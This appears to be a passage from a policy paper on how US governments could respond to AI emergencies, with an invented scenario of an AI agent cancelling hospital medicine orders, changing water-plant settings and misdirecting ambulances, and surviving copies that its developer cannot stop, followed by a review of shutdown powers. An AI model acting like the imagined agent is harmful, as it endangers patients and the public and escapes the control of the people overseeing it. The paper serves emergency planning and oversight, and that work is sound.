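Two capabilities ranked at or near the top under almost every strategy: mobilising institutions, and acting jointly with other countries. The paper therefore advises governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, down to the office if possible, and to check their existing contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps take few resources. The exception was the strategy that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off a model in use. Naming a lead institution seems to help a little in almost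 every case but to resolve very little by itself. HHS's trouble as the named lead for a pandemic is consistent with this.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, without a panel of outside experts. It calls the collection of ratings "underpowered" and says it puts little weight on the specific ranking. Many of the measures are untried, so the scores for how well they would work are informed guesses, and another team would have drawn up different scenarios.

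With the same reservations, the ratings suggest that governments are least able to improvise against loss of control. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so lacking one could make the others ineffective. Governments' greater difficulty with loss of control is plausible because they already have agencies, plans and practised staff for cyberattacks and epidemics.

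The pilot also treats a government as a single body with generic powers, so an American version would have to rate each capability separately for a county, a state and a federal agency. For example, a county hospital can disconnect its own copy of a faulty model the same day, but it cannot make the developer withdraw it from every other hospital.

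## An imagined AI incident under the rules of December 2026

The plans and laws described so far each cover part of an emergency, and following a single event from start to finish shows the gaps between them. The event below is invented, including the company and the casualties, but the rules are those in force in early December 2026.

At about 10 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, December 8, an AI agent that thousands of organisations use for routine work starts issuing harmful commands in Ohio, Mississippi and California. It cancels medicine orders in hospitals, changes treatment settings at water utilities and sends ambulances to the wrong addresses. That evening the developer, a San Francisco company large enough to be covered by SB 53, shuts down the service it hosts. Copies keep running on customers' own servers and in rented cloud accounts, and the developer cannot find or stop them all.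 Two people die on the first day, and six have died by the end of the third.

In the tables, "law" means a statute or regulation gives someone the job. "Custom" covers plans, presidential directives, contracts and ordinary practice. "Unassigned" means nobody has the job.

### The first hour

| Question | Answer | Assigned by |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | A nurse, a plant operator and a dispatcher, each seeing one fault | Custom; comparing the faults is unassigned |
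| Who must be told? | Managers and the software supplier | Custom |
| Who leads? | The head of each hospital, utility and dispatch centre | Custom |
| Who pays? | Each organisation | Law, by default |
| Who informs the public? | Nobody yet | Unassigned |

An Ohio hospital whose medicine orders have gone missing has no reason to call a water plant in Mississippi. It calls the supplier's help desk, so the developer may be the only organisation hearing from all three states, and no law requires it to tell anyone within the hour. Federal rules require phone companies to warn 911 centres within 30 minutes when the network that carries emergency calls fails, but they don't apply here because the calls are getting through and the fault is in the 911 centre's own software.

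The most useful decision at this stage is to disconnect the agent and work by hand. A county could decide in advance, at no cost, that a dispatch supervisor may do this without asking anyone.

### The first day

| Question | Answer | Assigned by |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | The developer, and perhaps a state fusion center | Custom |
| Who must be told? | A public safety agency, by the developer; water customers and state regulators, by the utilities; both within 24 hours | Law |
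| Who leads? | Governors in their own states; the FBI and CISA, if they treat it as a cyber incident | Law for governors; custom for federal agencies |
| Who pays? | States, cities, utilities and hospitals | Law, by default |
| Who informs the public? | Mayors, county officials and governors | Custom |

SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident, but a call to the San Francisco police would probably satisfy that duty, so officials in Ohio and Mississippi could learn the cause from the news rather than from the developer.

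The utilities' duty works better. Under federal drinking water rules, a utility must warn its customers and consult the state regulator within 24 hours if brief exposure to its water could make people seriously ill. The rule applies whether the cause is a broken pump, a hacker or an AI agent, so the deadline can start before anyone knows the cause. Hospitals and dispatch centres have no equivalent rule, and CISA's general reporting rule has not taken effect.

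The federal government also has three agencies that could lead the response to the consequences. The Department of Health and Human Services is responsible for hospitals, the Environmental Protection Agency for water, and CISA for emergency services. In the Colonial Pipeline case, when only fuel was short, the White House chose which department would lead over a weekend.

#### Warning the public

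FEMA runs the system that sends emergency messages to phones, radio and television, but approved state, local and tribal officials write most of them. A phone alert holds up to 360 characters and goes to everyone in a chosen area. Such an alert works for a town with unsafe water, because it can tell people to use bottled water without mentioning AI. The dispatch failure is harder to describe, because people can still reach an operator and a message that discouraged them from calling 911 would be dangerous. The county would do better to say that ambulances may be slow and that callers should repeat their address.

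The agent's other users need a separate warning. Phone alerts can't target them, because alerts are sent by location and these users are customers of one product in every state. Only the developer and its resellers have the customer list. CISA can publish a warning on its website, but a hospital's night supervisor is unlikely to see it there.

The first message may also be wrong. In January 2018 a Hawaii state employee sent a false missile warning to phones across the islands, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. A county warning people about a system nobody yet understands should draft its follow-up message before it sends the first. In some counties the dispatch centre also sends the alerts, so someone has to check early that the agent has no access to the alert system.

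### Three days

| Question | Answer | Assigned by |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices new cases? | Each state, counting its own | Custom; a national count is unassigned |
| Who must be told? | Other states and federal agencies, if officials choose | Custom |
| Who leads? | A Cyber Unified Coordination Group, if agencies form one; nobody for working out what the model is doing | Custom; unassigned |
| Who pays? | States and victims, unless Washington declares an emergency or opens the cyber recovery fund | Law |
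| Who informs the public? | Three governors, several federal departments and the developer | Custom; a single spokesman is unassigned |

By Friday, December 11, far more hospitals have switched off the agent as a precaution than it has harmed. These hospitals are in every state and are short of staff, so governors who would normally lend nurses to Ohio through EMAC are keeping their nurses at home.

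The count of six deaths is also probably too low. A coroner who certifies a heart patient's death as heart failure may never learn that software cancelled a dose. California might search hospital records for such cases while Mississippi waits for doctors to report them, and the two totals would then measure different things, as the states' COVID-19 figures did.

### Two weeks

| Question | Answer | Assigned by |
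|---|---|---|
| Who notices remaining copies? | Whoever comes across one | Unassigned |
| Who must be told? | Cal OES, by December 23; federal drug and device regulators, by December 22, if a medical device may have contributed to a death | Law |
| Who leads? | States and cities on recovery; nobody on when the agent is safe to use again | Custom; unassigned |
| Who pays? | Victims and insurers first, perhaps the developer after lawsuits | Law |
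| Who informs the public? | Nobody has to publish an account of the cause | Unassigned |

The written report that SB 53 requires is not yet due on December 22, two weeks after the first death. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death linked to a medical device to the Food and Drug Administration, but an agent that handles orders among many other tasks may not count as a device. Reports filed by either deadline would help investigators but come too late for anyone managing the emergency.

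No federal body has the job of investigating the incident afterwards, as the National Transportation Safety Board would investigate a plane crash. Three state inquiries and many lawsuits could each obtain some of the developer's logs and reach different conclusions.

### Would the Stafford Act apply?

A governor would first consider a major disaster declaration. The legal definition covers "any natural catastrophe" and, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2017) warns that a terrorist attack might not qualify if it involved something other than a fire or explosion. It adds that an attack with many deaths but little damage to public infrastructure may also fail the damage test. An incident that killed six people in hospitals but left the buildings undamaged would meet neither requirement.

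Past decisions support this. After the Los Angeles riots of 1992, the president declared a major disaster because of the fires, but later requests over civil unrest all failed, partly because the definition of a major disaster does not mention unrest. The closest precedent for a water system is Flint, Michigan. In January 2016, President Obama refused to declare a major disaster over lead in the city's water because the contamination did not result from a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion. He instead declared an emergency, which provided bottled water and filters.

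The realistic request would therefore be an emergency declaration, which has a broader test. Obama also used one in 2014, when a chemical spill left about 300,000 people in West Virginia without safe tap water. States that the agent had not yet harmed could also request one, since they would face an imminent threat.

The $5 million spending limit could be reached quickly, since St. Paul alone spent half that on its immediate response in 2025. The president can exceed the limit if lives remain at risk and no other help will come in time. The restrictions on what the money can buy matter more. FEMA could supply water, generators and medical teams in the three states, but it would be hard to justify paying to rebuild hospital software as urgent protective work. For-profit hospitals cannot apply to FEMA directly.

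Cyberattacks have so far produced no useful precedent, because none of the attacks on Colorado, Texas, St. Paul, Nevada or Colonial Pipeline led to a declaration. After ransomware hit Baltimore in 2019, at an estimated cost of $18 million, the president of the city council urged Maryland's governor to seek federal disaster aid, but no declaration followed.

FEMA can still help without a Stafford Act declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* notes that the agency frequently assists in incidents that have no declaration, often because they did not fit the act's definitions. FEMA staff joined Colorado's response in 2018 without one. But FEMA generally needs another agency to cover its costs in these cases, and no agency is an obvious candidate to do so for an AI incident.

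### Who could order the agent to stop?

The federal government has already forced an AI model offline once, in a way few lawyers had expected. On June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department letter ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it considered the method minor. Commerce lifted the order on June 30 after private negotiations. Fable returned worldwide the next day, and Mythos returned to about 100 vetted American institutions.

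Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security, a legal news site. No other agency reviewed the June order in advance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

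Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the authority plausible, but much less so for ordinary use of a model than for its weights. A customer who types a question never receives the weights. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that in January the House had felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Commerce's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export controls and do not count potential access to a technology as releasing it. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions.

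An export order would be a poor fit for the imagined incident, because the people in danger are American patients. The June order stopped American use only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. A company that could sort them might comply by cutting off foreigners and leaving the hospitals in Ohio connected. The episode shows that a company may obey a legally doubtful order within hours and argue about it later. A lawsuit over the order was filed 11 days after the letter.

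#### Governors

Ohio's governor could tell state agencies to disconnect the agent, and could probably use emergency powers to make Ohio hospitals do the same, but could not command a company in San Francisco. California's governor could try, although the explicit shutdown power the governor proposed in November has not become law. The company might argue that a California order unlawfully controlled business in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

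A governor's power is strongest over buildings inside the state. If the surviving copies were running in a Virginia data centre, Virginia's governor would have the best claim of any governor to close it, but the state would have no casualties and its governor might not know the copies were there.

#### The Defense Production Act

An order to stop would rest on the act's allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "in such manner, upon such conditions" as the national defence requires. That wording could cover almost anything, but agencies have barely used the power since the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, which discusses a Pentagon threat to make Anthropic supply its models without usage restrictions, Rozenshtein (2026) noted that courts have grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague wording. Critics of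 an earlier use of the act on AI companies argued that it concerns production, not restriction. In a 2024 legal memo, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the Institute for Law & AI found that argument dubious but considered aggressive use of the power unlikely.

It is also unclear how much of the act stayed in force after its September 2026 expiry date. In October the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under the act's funding provisions, so the administration was still using part of it. Government lawyers would need to confirm that the powers of compulsion were also in force before anyone signed an order.

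The act would be more useful for recovery. The government could use it to move hospitals up the queue for repair firms. It also lets the president approve voluntary agreements that protect companies from antitrust claims, so rival cloud providers could search for the copies together.

#### Emergency economic and communications powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An American company's accident in American hospitals meets neither condition. The act also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay calls using the act "even shakier" than using export law.

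Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president, in a national emergency, to shut down radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this wording might cover most computers and data centres, but adds that nobody has ever used the power and that courts might well refuse to apply it to AI. Closing a whole data centre would also cut off every other customer in the building, possibly including hospitals.

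#### Courts and companies

A state attorney general could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. In the closest federal precedent, the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, relying on the All Writs Act, a general law on court orders. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying the government wanted authority Congress had chosen not to give it. An order to switch off a system requires less of a company than an order to build one, so it should stand a better chance. A warrant like the one the FBI used to clean hacked email servers in 2021 could reach copies on other people's machines, but it requires evidence of a crime, and an accident may not involve one.

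A voluntary shutdown would be quickest. The developer can withdraw its own service, and cloud providers can usually suspend a customer whose account endangers others. No law sets a deadline for them to decide, and a provider that suspends the wrong account could face a lawsuit. Officials would probably call the companies and mention the powers described above. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, says that having a power available is sometimes enough leverage.

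Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants companies to get written notice, a fixed time to respond and make repairs, and an appeal before any global shutdown, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe. These steps make sense for a suspected weakness like the one in June, when, as British lawmakers noted, hospitals were using Fable when it went offline. In the imagined incident, people are already dying, but few would call the number of deaths catastrophic, so the exception would have to be wider. A short-term order with written reasons and a court hearing within days would protect the company without waiting for more deaths.

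It is just as unclear how a hospital would decide whether to reconnect the agent. Maldonado notes that Commerce never published what had satisfied it in June, so the hospital would have no standard to follow.

### If a foreign government were behind it

If investigators instead found signs on the second day that a foreign intelligence service had taken over the agent, the hospitals would still need to disconnect it and find their patients' medicine, but the federal role would be much clearer. The FBI would have a culprit to pursue, the intelligence agencies would have a reason to collect information, and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would almost certainly form. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, could act against the attackers' machines abroad, which no governor can do.

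Some legal doubts would also be smaller. The emergency would come from abroad, and successive presidents have renewed the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015. The president could freeze the attackers' assets and bar companies from renting them servers, though this would not by itself stop copies in American accounts. The Communications Act gives the president broader power over wire networks, but only in a state or threat of war. The president could more easily declare a Stafford Act emergency without waiting for governors to ask, on the ground that responding to a foreign attack is mainly a federal responsibility.

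Secrecy would make the response harder for states and cities. Under an executive order from 2010, a governor may see classified information without a background investigation. Other state and local officials need a clearance, normally no higher than secret, and most hospital directors and county emergency managers have none. Federal agencies would have to write an unclassified version of the information that told these officials which systems to disconnect without revealing how the government knew. If that took two days, a governor could know the cause of the incident but be unable to tell a county why its water plant should stay offline.

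Company reports could also become less reliable. The federal law that protects firms when they share signs of a cyberattack runs only until December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Unless Congress renewed it, the protection would lapse on the fourth day of this timeline, just as the evidence was emerging. If a foreign service hijacked the agent without touching its weights, the six deaths might not fit any kind of incident that SB 53 requires the company to report, even though the company might have to report the same deaths if they were an accident.

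### The gaps and the smallest changes

| Gap | Smallest change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compares a fault in a hospital with one in a water plant | Have fusion centers accept reports of AI failures whatever the cause, and send them to one CISA desk the same day | Governors and CISA |
| The developer's 24-hour warning can stop at one police force | Send it to Cal OES, and require Cal OES to alert the affected states | California Legislature |
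| A hijacked agent may fall outside SB 53 | Add deaths caused by a hijacked model to the list of reportable incidents | California Legislature |
| No public alert can reach one product's customers | Require suppliers, in public contracts, to keep a contact list and warn every customer within an hour of confirming a danger | Any state or city that buys AI |
| No agency has to explain what the model is doing or when it is safe to restart | Give CAISI both jobs in the federal cyber plan, with a duty officer | White House |
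| States cannot tell whether an AI failure qualifies for federal aid | Publish guidance on when it counts as a Stafford Act emergency and which costs are eligible | FEMA |
| No power clearly allows an emergency shutdown | Authorize a temporary order with written reasons, notice to affected states and a court hearing within days | Congress |
| County and hospital staff cannot read classified warnings | Issue an unclassified list of what to disconnect alongside any classified warning | FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies |
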